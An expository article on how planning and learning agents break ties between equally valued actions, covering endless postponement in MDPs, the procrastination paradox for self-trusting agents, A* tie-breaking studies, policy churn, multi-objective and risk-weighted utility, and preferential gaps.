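| Policy | Loss from inferior actions | Value never collected | Reward earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Settle at once | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a coin once, then settle or wait forever | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

*Thrifty and equalizing policies* credits the idea to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's work on gambling problems, and notes that Blackwell used it in 1970 for problems with total rewards. In a finite MDP with discounting, every policy is equalizing because $V^*$ is bounded and $\gamma^t$ goes to zero, so a policy only needs to be greedy to be optimal.

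Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* credits the analysis of non-negative rewards to Blackwell and that of non-positive rewards to Ralph Strauch. If no reward is positive, every greedy policy is optimal even without discounting, because the value still ahead is never positive and so the reward a greedy policy has already collected never falls below $V^*$. The same argument applies to the minimum risk of disaster in the safety-first model.

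For example, suppose someone owes 1, with no interest or deadline. Paying costs 1 and postponing costs nothing. The optimal value is 0, postponing is the only greedy action, and a debtor who postpones forever pays nothing.

### Achieving a goal and avoiding a harm

An agent that maximises its probability of reaching a goal gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so its rewards are non-negative. An agent that minimises its probability of disaster gets −1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, so its rewards are non-positive.

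A traveller who wants to reach the mill can walk in circles outside its door. Every step is greedy, because the best achievable probability of getting in stays at 1, but the traveller never goes in. If the traveller wants only to avoid drowning, circling forever on dry land succeeds. Greedy policies therefore work in the safety-first model when an endless run counts as safe, but they can fail when safety requires reaching an exit, because the agent must then achieve a goal as well as avoid a harm.

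An agent can also test a policy by checking whether taking any other first action and then following the policy would do better. This test is reliable when rewards are non-negative. Always waiting is worth 0 and finishing is worth 1, so the policy of always waiting fails the test. When rewards are non-positive, the test can miss an improvement. For the debtor who always pays at once, postponing for one step and then paying also costs 1, so the policy passes the test even though never paying costs 0.

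| Rewards | Taking actions that are best under $V^*$ | Finding no better first action under the policy's own value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None negative | Can lead to endless waiting | Guarantees optimality |
| None positive | Guarantees optimality | Can miss the gain from endless waiting |

A problem with both kinds of reward can have both faults.

### Cycles that cost nothing

In shortest-path planning, these ties appear as cycles with a total cost of zero. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, illustrate them with a single location where the agent can stay at cost $a$ or leave for its destination at cost $b$. The Bellman equation for the lowest cost $J$ is

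$$J = \min\{a + J,\; b\}.$$

| Cost of staying, $a$ | Cost of leaving, $b$ | Optimal choice | Solutions for $J$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | Leave | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Stay forever | Every number up to 1 |
| 0 | −1 | Leave | Every number up to −1 |

The middle row is the debt, and the bottom row is the finish-or-wait problem with a cost of −1 in place of a reward of 1. When $a = 0$, the equation no longer determines the lowest cost, so a planner's solution can satisfy the equation without being the lowest cost.

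If value iteration starts from an estimate of −5 in the bottom row, the update takes the lower of −5 and −1, so the estimate stays at −5. Staying then looks strictly better than leaving, so the planner never leaves. If staying cost 0.01, the estimate would rise by 0.01 per sweep and reach the correct value of −1 after 400 sweeps.

Ties can make policy iteration alternate forever or settle on a worse policy. In the bottom row, a planner whose initial policy is to stay switches to leaving, which lowers its cost from 0 to −1. Staying once and then leaving also costs −1, so if the planner breaks the tie by changing its action, it switches back and may alternate forever. Keeping the current action whenever it ties for best would prevent this. But in the middle row, a planner whose initial policy is to leave would keep leaving under that rule, at a cost of 1, although staying forever costs nothing.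 Bertsekas and Yu remark that a suitable tie-breaking rule may not be obvious in general.

They add a small cost $\delta$ to every step before the destination. A policy that is certain to arrive then costs an extra $\delta$ times its expected number of steps. If the lowest cost was finite before this change, a policy that may never arrive now has infinite cost from at least one starting state. In the finish-or-wait problem with $\delta = 0.01$, finishing at once is worth 0.99, waiting once first is worth 0.98, and waiting forever is worth minus infinity.

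The cost $\delta$ added to each step must be small because it also affects the choice of route. Suppose one route takes 100 steps and costs 1, and another takes 2 steps and costs 1.5. With $\delta = 0.01$, the totals are 2 and 1.52, so the planner picks the wrong route. It picks the right one only if $\delta$ is below $0.5/98$, or about 0.005. Bertsekas and Yu avoid needing to know this threshold by lowering $\delta$ towards zero during policy iteration. They prove that if the method starts with a policy that is certain to reach the goal, the costs of its policies converge to the lowest cost achievable by such policies.

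This remedy suits an agent that is supposed to arrive, but it would make the debtor pay. When no step has a negative cost, Bertsekas and Yu also show how to transform the problem so that value iteration finds the lowest cost over all policies, including those that never arrive.

### Loops under a maximum-cost objective

Giving every step a cost does not prevent loops if the agent cares only about its most costly step. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that minimise the largest single-step cost on a trip, for instance because one very dangerous step matters more than many mildly dangerous ones. Once a robot has taken a step with a cost of 20, further steps with costs of 20 or less do not raise this maximum.

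In their grid world, most cells cost 20. To get from the left side to the goal on the right, the robot must pass through a cell that costs 30 or one that costs 90. If it stays on the left forever, its maximum cost is 20, so crossing is strictly worse. After crossing through the 30 cell, it can loop through any cells that cost up to 30 without raising its maximum, so looping ties with going to the goal.

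If we ignore accidental slips, the lowest achievable maximum $J$ for a robot on the left that has already incurred a cost of 20 satisfies $J = \min\{J, 30\}$, which has the same form as the equation for a free cycle. Every number up to 30 solves this equation, although Zhang and colleagues state that value iteration for this objective converges to a unique solution. Value iteration that starts at 20 stays there, which is the value for a robot that never crosses, while starting anywhere above 30 leads to 30, the value for a robot that does.

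They solve the looping problem by setting a deadline and a large penalty for missing it. In their first experiment, the robot has 200 steps to arrive, and the penalty is a million. This is equivalent to 200 sweeps of value iteration from a starting estimate of a million. If the robot stayed on the left to avoid the 30 cell, it would incur the penalty at the end. Since the penalty is finite, the robot would still choose the 90 cell over the 30 cell if this lowered its chance of missing the deadline by more than 0.00006.

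An agent with a deadline can still waste time before it. In the finish-or-wait problem with 200 steps, finishing and waiting tie until the last step, so the agent may wait 199 times. If it does, and the real deadline comes one step earlier than it thinks, it earns nothing. A planner that starts a new 200-step calculation at every step may never finish, because it always appears to have 199 steps to spare.

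The run that Zhang and colleagues report shows some of this wandering. The robot takes 28 steps and enters the 30 cell five times. Some of these visits may be accidental, since the robot often slips into a neighbouring cell, but after the first visit the objective does not penalise further ones. In a second experiment, they add total cost as a lower priority, which penalises every unnecessary step when the maximum is tied. Adding total cost would not by itself make the robot cross from the left, because staying there is strictly better on the first priority, so the robot still needs the deadline.

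### The procrastination paradox

So far, the agent has waited because its Q-values assume that it will finish later, while its tie-breaking rule ensures that it won't. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related problem in 2013 for agents that reason by formal proof. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave the decision to its successor, an identical agent in an identical situation.

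The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or find a proof that someone will press it later. If the agent trusts its successor's proofs, the outcome is just as good in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. The successor and every agent after it reason in the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

In the formal version, the agent presses by default and may choose another action only if it has a proof that the action has at least as high an expected utility. Pressing has utility 1, so to wait, the agent must prove that its successor will achieve at least 1. The successor either presses, for a utility of 1, or has a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. The argument also requires assuming that whatever the successor can prove is true.

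If both agents use the same formal theory, this assumption adds to that theory the claim that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a theory that can prove "if this statement is provable in this theory, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A theory that includes this claim for every statement can therefore prove anything, including that waiting is as good as pressing.

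An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that they are reliable, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. For the same reason, it can't approve a harmless change to its own program if the new version will rely on the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle and note that it also keeps the agent from procrastinating. A method that lets agents trust their successors has to avoid bringing back the procrastination paradox.

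Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically avoid the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

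### Reflective oracles and the missing base case

Reflective oracles give a version of the paradox that needs no proofs. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given number, even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability equals that number, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose each agent in an endless line must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and may do anything if that probability is 1. Let $b_i$ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent $i$ or a later agent presses the button. If $b_i$ were below 1, then $b_{i+1}$ would be too, because it leaves out agent $i$. Agent $i$ would then have to press the button, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every $b_i$ is 1.

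That leaves every agent free to do nothing. If none of them presses the button, the only remaining condition is $b_i = b_{i+1}$, which the oracle can satisfy by falsely answering 1 every time.

The argument is an induction without a base case. It shows that whether the button gets pressed at one step depends on the next step, but it never reaches a step where an agent must act. With only 1,000 agents, the others may all leave the button to the last one, who has to press it if they haven't because no one comes after.

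An agent can build a base case into its reasoning by trusting only successors that use a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a numbered sequence of theories in which each can assert that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with theory 7 can hand over the decision at most seven times. The agent with theory 0 can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But this agent also can't approve any further changes to its program, however harmless.

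### Continuous utility

Trust can continue forever if the goal is to avoid a harm. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements, each of which proves the next free of contradictions. Fallenstein notes that an earlier sequence by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff allowed full trust in every successor, but its theories proved some false statements.

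For a goal such as never destroying the world, it is enough that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the theory proved that the world would never be destroyed, but the world would in fact be destroyed at step 500. If the world is computable, the theory could also prove that the destruction occurs, since this only requires computing the first 500 steps, and the two proofs would contradict each other. The agent knows that its successor's theory is consistent, so it can trust the proof that the world will never be destroyed.

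This doesn't work for the claim that someone will eventually press the button. If the claim is false, no finite calculation can show that it is false, because someone might always press at a later step. Endless trust, like a greedy policy, is safe for avoiding a harm but not for achieving a goal.

Discounting puts the goal in a form that finite calculations can check. Suppose pressing the button at step $t$ is worth $0.99^t$, and a successor's theory proves that the outcome is worth at least 0.5. If no one has pressed the button before step 69, pressing it then or later is worth less than 0.5, so the proof must have been wrong. Fallenstein and Soares use this property to let an agent that maximises a discounted total trust an endless series of successors, but they consider the overall problem unsolved.

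A more general proposal is to require utility to be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change total utility only by an arbitrarily small amount. (This differs from the continuity axiom for lotteries.) A utility function that is 1 if someone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise violates this requirement, because the first press changes utility by 1 however late it happens.

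Some people may not want their utility to be continuous, because continuity would imply that for some finite time, a flourishing civilisation that lasts that long and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever. Someone who rejects this for every finite time needs another way to avoid the paradox.

### Whether only infinite settings are affected

A common objection is that endless postponement can't happen in practice because no real line of agents is infinite, and that many methods of reasoning give strange results in infinite problems. One reply is that people see at once that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a formal account of good reasoning should yield the same conclusion.

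Postponement can also be a problem in finite settings. An agent with a known deadline may wait until the last possible step, and an agent that waits through all of its 1,000 steps earns as little as one that waits forever. If the agent doesn't know when the process will end, or keeps moving its planning horizon forward, its calculations can look the same as in the infinite problem.

The objection does have force when the agent's model includes the ordinary risks of delay. If the button has a one in a million chance of breaking at each step, waiting is worth at most 0.999999, so an agent that calculates correctly presses at once. The paradox mainly affects agents whose models assume that delay never reduces the value they can achieve, a common simplification in planning problems without discounting.

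## Index order, rounding and coin flips among tied actions

When two actions tie, a program has to return one of them. It can take the one that comes first in its list (index order), keep the action its current policy takes, or choose at random. It can also compare the computed values to the last digit, so that rounding error determines the choice. With exact values, discounting and a single reward, all four methods give the same expected return. They can still produce different policies and running times, and an agent that doesn't evaluate its options linearly can lose value by choosing at random.

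Rounding error can also break ties, though programmers rarely intend it to. Suppose one road pays 0.1 and then 0.2, while another pays 0.3 at once, and there is no discounting. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.30000000000000004, so the first road appears better by about $5 \times 10^{-17}$, and a rule that covers only exact ties doesn't apply. To prevent this, a programmer can treat values as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, such as $10^{-8}$.

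Index order is the usual default, because standard functions for finding a maximum return the first position where it occurs. It makes runs repeatable, but if a hundred carts use the same program, it sends all of them down the same one of two equally good roads. Coin flips would divide them between the roads. (An observer can't tell from random choices alone whether the agent has a tie or no preference at all.)

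### One value function, several printed policies

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning includes a problem in which a gambler bets on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4. He wins his stake on heads, loses it on tails, and stops when he has 100 or nothing. He can't stake more than he has or more than he needs to reach 100. The value of each amount of capital is his best chance of reaching 100 from there.

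With 50, his only best choice is to stake everything, for a chance of 0.4. With 51, two stakes tie. Let $x$ be his best chance with 4. With 2 or with 52, he does best to stake as much as he is allowed, so his chance is $0.4x$ with 2 and $0.4 + 0.6x$ with 52. His two options at 51 are therefore worth

$$\text{stake 1:}\quad 0.4\,(0.4 + 0.6x) + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.24x,$$

$$\text{stake 49:}\quad 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.4x = 0.4 + 0.24x.$$

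Both give a chance of about 0.4031. Ties like this occur at many levels of capital, and Weatherwax shows how much the printed policy depends on the way a program handles them. The program checks the possible stakes one at a time and switches to a new one if it looks better than the best so far.

| Order of stakes | Switch if the new stake is better by | Printed policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low to high | more than $10^{-8}$ | The textbook's jagged graph, with the smallest tied stakes |
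| Low to high | any amount | A different graph, because rounding settles ties |
| High to low | any amount | Another graph |
| High to low | more than $10^{-8}$ | The largest stake allowed, at every level |

Weatherwax calls the last policy trivial, but it is optimal, because Dubins and Savage proved that staking as much as possible is a best strategy when the coin is unfavourable. Much of the intricate shape of the textbook's graph comes from the tie-breaking rule, not from the gambling problem itself. Comparing two programs' values is therefore a better way to check whether they agree on such a problem than comparing their actions.

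The textbook also allows a stake of 0, which leaves the gambler's capital unchanged and so ties with the best stake at every level of capital. A program that always took the smallest tied stake would never bet, another case of endless waiting. Weatherwax's loop avoids this by starting at a stake of 1.

The tolerance has to be larger than the rounding error and smaller than any difference that matters. With a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the gambler gives up at most $10^{-8}$ of his chance of winning with each bet.

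### Why policy iteration keeps the current action

Policy iteration normally stops because it can't return to an earlier policy. Each improvement raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Switching between tied actions doesn't raise any state's value, so this argument doesn't rule out going back to an earlier policy.

A program that changes its action at every tie could switch forever between the mill's equally good cranks, A and B, or between staying and leaving in a cycle that carries no penalty. Keeping the current action when there is a tie prevents this.

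Index order also stops the switching when the values are exact, because the first of the tied actions stays the same once the values stop changing. With rounding, each of two tied actions, A and B, may look better by $10^{-16}$ when the program evaluates the policy that uses the other, so the program can keep switching. A small tolerance together with a preference for the current action prevents switching in both cases. The final policy then depends on the initial one, so a program that starts with B ends with B.

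### Ties in A* search

When a program searches for a lowest-cost route, the way it breaks ties can determine whether it finds an answer in the time available. A*, a standard method for such problems, adds the cost so far, $g$, to an estimate of the remaining cost, $h$, for each state it has reached. It then expands a state with the lowest total, $f = g + h$, by generating every state that one action leads to from there. If $h$ never overestimates, the first route the program completes is a lowest-cost route, however it breaks ties.

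Let $f^*$ be the cost of the cheapest route. If the estimates are also consistent from one step to the next, A* has to expand every state with $f$ below $f^*$ and never expands one above it. Tie-breaking determines how many of the states with $f$ exactly equal to $f^*$ it expands before it finds the goal. These states, called the final plateau, can make up most of the search. *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026) explains that a colouring puzzle has many ties partly because $f$ is a whole number that is small compared with the number of states waiting.

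The 1968 paper that introduced A* allowed ties on $f$ to be broken arbitrarily, except that goals came first. Preferring the state with the lowest $h$ later became standard. States that also tie on $h$ need a further rule, such as taking the oldest or the newest, so the program orders states lexicographically by $f$, $h$ and time of entry.

Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, tested these rules on 1,104 problems from planning competitions, with limits of five minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. They also built 620 problems in which most actions are free. The table shows how many problems each rule solved with one of their two heuristics, and the figures for the random rules are rounded.

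| Rule for states with equal $f$ | Standard problems | Problems with many free actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest first | 443 | – |
| Newest first | 558 | – |
| Random | 449 | – |
| Lowest $h$, then oldest | 558 | 256 |
| Lowest $h$, then newest | 565 | 279 |
| Lowest $h$, then random | 559 | 262 |
| Lowest $h$, then rotating depth, then oldest | 571 | 284 |
| Lowest $h$, then rotating depth, then newest | 575 | 264 |
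| Lowest $h$, then rotating depth, then random | 571 | 288 |

Taking the newest state first does about as well as the standard preference for low $h$. If a new state has the same $f$ as its parent, its $g$ cannot be lower, so its $h$ cannot be higher. Taking the newest state first therefore tends to favour low $h$ too.

Zero-cost actions make ties harder to break. Suppose a delivery firm counts only fuel, so driving has a cost but loading and unloading do not. Loading a parcel leaves $g$ and often $h$ unchanged, so the program may have to search through thousands of ways to load and unload that tie on both numbers. A better estimate can't always help, because some states are only a few zero-cost actions from the goal, and their true remaining cost is 0. In two competition domains with many zero-cost actions, taking the newest of the tied states could reduce the number of states evaluated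 to less than a tenth.

Asai and Fukunaga's remedy is to take a state from each depth in turn, where depth is the number of steps since the search entered the plateau. Taking the oldest state keeps the search near the entrance, while taking the newest sends it deep and can miss a nearby goal. Choosing at random also mostly keeps the search near the entrance. With 100 states at depth 1 and one at depth 2, for example, the chance of picking the deeper state is 1 in 101. The rule doesn't change the order when all actions have positive costs. With a heuristic that is very fast to compute, the extra bookkeeping slightly reduced the number of standard problems solved.

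Nine years later, Fukunaga (2026), in _Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau_, proved that for any two of nine common rules, each does better than the other on some problem, even when every action has a positive cost. Suppose 1,001 states tie after the first expansion, and only one of them leads to the goal. A rule expands 2 states in total if it takes that state first and 1,002 if it takes it last, while a random choice expands 502 on average. In a small grid maze, preferring low $h$ and then the oldest state takes 10 expansions, while preferring low $h$ and then the newest takes 27. Reflecting the maze across its diagonal swaps the two results, because the program still tries the directions in the same order.

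If $h$ is positive everywhere except at goals, multiplying it by any number below 1 makes the number of expansions independent of the tie-breaking rule, but only because the program must then expand every state in the final plateau. In the example with 1,001 tied states, every rule would take 1,002 expansions, which is the worst case.

A more useful adjustment resembles the small step cost that Bertsekas and Yu use to stop endless loops. According to Fukunaga, Corrêa and colleagues (2018), in _Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A* Algorithm_, add a tiny cost to every action and break ties by the exact remaining cost, including these additions. They prove that this always gives the fewest possible expansions. But computing the exact remaining cost requires solving the problem, so they also tested practical approximations, the best of which solved significantly more problems than the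 standard rule.

### Near-ties during learning

A learning program constantly updates its estimates, so the ranking of two nearly equal actions can change repeatedly. If their estimated values are 7.00 and 6.99, an update that lowers the first by 0.02 changes the greedy action, even if the update was meant for a different state.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared copies of the same neural network one update apart in two programs that learn Atari games. On average, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states in one program and about 6% in the other. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change 10% of the greedy actions, the median answer was 1,000. At a rate of 10% per update, ten million updates would change the greedy action about a million times in each state.

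Exact ties explain little of this switching. Schaul and colleagues gave the programs many redundant actions with the same effects, and the rate hardly changed. Most switches were not between equivalent actions. Small gaps in value did contribute, since a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the others substantially reduced the switching. Schaul and colleagues think the main cause is noisy updates combined with a network in which each update affects every state. Programs that store a separate value for each state and action switch much less.

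Many of the switches reduce performance little or not at all. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had stopped improving. Switching can also help by making the program try different actions. In many games, the program learned well without any deliberately random moves. When Schaul and colleagues removed those moves and also had the program act with a copy of the network that was updated only occasionally, its performance often collapsed.

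*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) later examined the harm as well. It distinguished unintended changes in the values from unintended changes in the policy, and described how each contributes to the other and biases further learning.

### When two good actions average to a bad one

Switching between equally good actions is harmful when the agent learns a list of values and applies a non-linear utility function to it. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with three objectives and the utility function

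$$U(v_1, v_2, v_3) = 2v_1 - v_2 v_3.$$

The agent starts in state A, where one action leads to state B and the other to state C. In both B and C, it has two actions, both of which end the run.

| Route | Reward list | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To B, first action | (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| To B, second action | (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| To C, first action | (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 = 7 |
| To C, second action | (0, −5, −5) | 0 − 25 = −25 |

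Going to B is best, with a utility of 9 whichever of the two actions the agent takes there. If the agent breaks this tie with a fair coin, its Q-value for going to B, which is a list of expected rewards, settles at the average of the two actions' lists, (7, −3, −3). The utility of this average is 14 − 9 = 5. Going to C has the list (8, −3, −3) and a utility of 7, so the agent goes to C and gets 7 instead of 9.

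No run through B produces (7, −3, −3) or a utility of 5. The coin flip at B does not itself reduce the agent's utility, but it distorts the estimate the agent uses to make its earlier choice. If the agent always takes the first action at B, the list for going there is (7, −1, −5), which correctly gives a utility of 9.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If the agent takes the first action with probability $x$, the utility of the average list is

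$$14 - (5 - 4x)(1 + 4x) = 9 - 16x + 16x^2.$$

This is below 7 whenever $x$ is between about 0.15 and 0.85, so the agent is protected only if it takes one of the two actions much more often than the other.

Vamplew and colleagues compared random tie-breaking with two fixed rules over many combinations of learning rate and amount of exploration, running 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination. With random tie-breaking, the agent ended up going to C in the vast majority of trials over much of the range tested, especially at moderate learning rates. At a low rate, one run through B barely moves the estimate, and at a high rate the estimate jumps from near one list to near the other. At a moderate rate, it often lands halfway between them.

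Preferring the lower-numbered action led to 1,493 fewer wrong results, almost 30% of all trials. But this rule also favours going to B from A, because that action has the lower number. Preferring the higher-numbered action has the opposite bias and still led to 1,385 fewer wrong results. More than 90% of the improvement therefore came from avoiding random choice.

### What a fixed rule leaves uncured

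Even with a fixed rule, all trials went wrong for some settings. Vamplew and colleagues suspect this happens because the agent's estimates start too high and fall towards the true values at different times. Meanwhile, the two actions at B are rarely exactly tied, so the fixed rule doesn't apply and the agent keeps switching between them. The average list is then about the same as when a coin flip breaks ties.

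A small real difference in reward helps more. When Vamplew and colleagues lowered the first reward of one action at B by 0.0001, the agent found the best route in almost all trials, although it still broke ties at random. The other action was now slightly better, so the agent could settle on it. They suggest that the frequent switching found by Schaul and colleagues could make the problem worse for agents that learn several objectives with neural networks.

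Randomness in the environment has the same effect, and no tie-breaking rule can remove it. Suppose one action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and another always gives (8, −3, −3). Each run with the first action has a utility of 9, but the agent learns the average, (7, −3, −3), and rates the action at 5. In the experiments, all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or below ended with the wrong action.

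Whether it is the wrong action depends on what the agent cares about. A patient cares about the outcome of her own treatment, so the average of the utilities, 9, is the number that matters. A delivery company may care about its average time and fuel over thousands of trips, in which case the utility of the average list, 5, matters instead. For that company, flipping a coin at B is worse than always taking the same action.

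If all rewards arrive at the end of a run, the patient's agent can avoid the error by calculating the utility of each result and learning the average utility. If rewards arrive during the run, it must also track the rewards it has already collected, as with thresholds.

Non-linear utility also makes an agent sensitive to errors that raise all its estimates by the same amount. With a weighted sum, such errors cancel out. In a test by Vamplew and colleagues with a time threshold of 13 steps, an error of this kind moved a 14-step plan from eighth place to first because the plan then appeared to meet the threshold.

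### A coin flip that is worth less than either gamble

An agent that makes no error in learning or calculation can also rank a coin flip between equally good options below the options themselves. Doody shows this in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* for risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that Lara Buchak defends as a better account of caution than ordinary expected utility. The theory values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible gain above it, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's standard example of a cautious agent has $r(p) = p^2$.

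Suppose the horse Easy Street wins with probability 1/4. A bet for her pays 4 if she wins and 2 if she doesn't. A bet against her pays 1 if she wins and 3 if she doesn't. With payoffs equal to utilities, the two bets are worth

$$2 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^2 \times 2 = 2.125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + \left(\tfrac34\right)^2 \times 2 = 2.125.$$

They tie. If the agent flips a fair coin to decide between them, she gets 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which is worth

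$$1 + \left(\tfrac78\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac18\right)^2 = 2.03125.$$

She should therefore refuse to flip the coin, although she doesn't care which bet she gets. Doody finds her refusal hard to justify as caution. The coin flip has the same mean (2.5) and variance (0.75) as each bet. Its payoffs cover a wider range, but a wider range alone doesn't make a gamble riskier.

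The problem can also affect earlier choices. Suppose one door leads to three prizes, the two bets and 2.125 in cash, and the agent can take one of them. A second door leads to a single prize of 2.0625 in cash. She prefers each of the three prizes to the single one. But if she expects to pick among the three at random, the first door is worth exactly 2 to her, so she opens the second.

She could instead consider the prizes one at a time, either taking the first or rejecting it and then picking at random between the other two.

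| Prize considered first | Worth if she takes it | Worth if she rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet for Easy Street | 2.125 | 1.984 |
| Bet against Easy Street | 2.125 | 2.078 |
| Cash | 2.125 | 2.031 |

One agent always takes whichever prize comes first. A program that breaks ties by index order makes the same choice, but arbitrarily. The agent strictly prefers the first prize, and her preference changes when someone rearranges the table. Doody objects that the order in which people consider their options shouldn't affect what it is rational to choose.

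Her defender can reply that she should settle on a prize in advance. If she is certain she will take the cash, the first door is worth 2.125 and she opens it. Doody's argument requires only that it is reasonable for her to be unsure, since she has no reason to expect one pick over another. He grants that a defender may be able to overcome these problems, but with drawbacks.

### Why averaging changes the value

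A coin flip between two options gives each outcome the average of its probabilities under the two. If the agent's evaluation is linear in probabilities, the coin flip has the average of the two options' values, so a coin flip between tied options has the same value as either one. The independence axiom guarantees this because, if $p$ and $q$ tie, mixing $p$ with $q$ is as good as mixing $q$ with $q$, which is just $q$. Strict priority satisfies independence, so a coin flip between tied options is as good as either one there too.

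Buchak's theory breaks the link because it squares the probabilities:

| Payoff of at least | Chance, bet for | Chance, bet against | Chance, coin flip | Average of the two bets' squares | Square for the coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the coin flip loses a little in every row. The losses add up to 0.094, the difference between 2.125 and 2.03125.

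In Vamplew and colleagues' example, the average of the reward lists is linear in the probabilities, but the agent then applies a utility function that multiplies two of the averages. A utility function that only adds weighted rewards would not cause this problem. For example, if the utility were the sum of the three rewards, both lists at B would be worth 1, and so would their average.

Other utility functions can lead an agent to overvalue a coin flip. Suppose an agent divides food between two people, and its utility is the smaller of the two shares. The allocations (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both worth 0, but their average, (2, 2), is worth 2. An agent that learns average lists and breaks the tie at random would choose this coin flip over a certain (1, 1), and one person would get nothing every time. If the same two people share food every day and only their long-run averages matter, the coin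 flip is worth 2, and a program that breaks the tie by index order would always give the same person nothing.

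## Ties and missing preferences

An agent that picks at random between two options may value them equally, or it may have no ranking of them. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish these cases. Suppose two roads are both worth 7 to a planner. If someone lowers the toll on one of them by 0.01, the planner takes that road every time. Now suppose a woman can't decide between a job at the mill and a job at sea, and the miller raises his offer slightly. She prefers the new offer to the old one but still can't decide between the mill and the sea, so she didn't value the two jobs equally.

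The roads are tied, while the woman has a preferential gap between the jobs. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines a sweetening of an option as anything the agent prefers to it. If two options tie, the agent prefers every sweetening of one to the other. If the agent has a preferential gap between them, there is at least one sweetening (or worsening) of one that it neither prefers nor disprefers to the other.

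Gaps often arise when an agent cares about several things and has no rate of exchange between them. For example, the woman might score jobs for pay and adventure, and prefer one job to another only if the first is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

| Job | Pay | Adventure | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, at the mill | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A+, at the mill with a raise | 6 | 2 | 8 |
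| B, at sea | 2 | 5 | 7 |

She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between either of them and B. Someone who ranked jobs by the sum of their scores would be tied between A and B, so the raise would make them prefer A+ to B. A large enough improvement can also give her a preference where she had none. She would prefer a mill job with scores of 6 and 5 to the job at sea.

The test can mislead when the agent's judgements are noisy. If she really valued the jobs by their sums but misjudged each sum by a point or two, she would sometimes pick B over A+. But her choices should then shift steadily towards the mill as the raise grows, whereas with a gap in her preferences they needn't shift at all.

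### Why a fixed tie-breaker fails

Suppose the woman holds A+ and can swap it for B. If she takes B, she can then swap it for A. She has no preference in either swap. If she always accepts whatever is new, she makes both swaps and ends up at the mill without the raise, which is worse than where she began. Ties can't cause this loss, because if A+ tied with B and B tied with A, A+ would tie with A.

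Keeping the current job avoids the loss, but it fails if the offers come in the opposite order. Starting from A, she refuses B and never gets the chance to swap B for A+.

| Rule when there is no preference | Offers run from A+ to B to A | Offers run from A to B to A+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the new offer | A | A+ |
| Keep the current job | A+ | A |
| Index order, listed as A, B, A+ | A | A |
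| Fair coin | A+ half the time, otherwise B or A | A half the time, otherwise B or A+ |

Breaking ties by index order would work well on both sequences if the list were A+, B, A, because that order matches her preference for A+ over A. But an agent that always follows such a list has a complete ranking of the three options, and an observer would conclude that it prefers A+ to B and B to A.

### The Caprice Rule and Strong Maximality

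Under Elliott Thornley's Caprice Rule, an agent instead remembers the options it has turned down and must never choose anything it likes less than one of them. Once the woman has given up A+ for B, she must refuse A. She can still end up with A+ or B, and her preferences are as incomplete as before.

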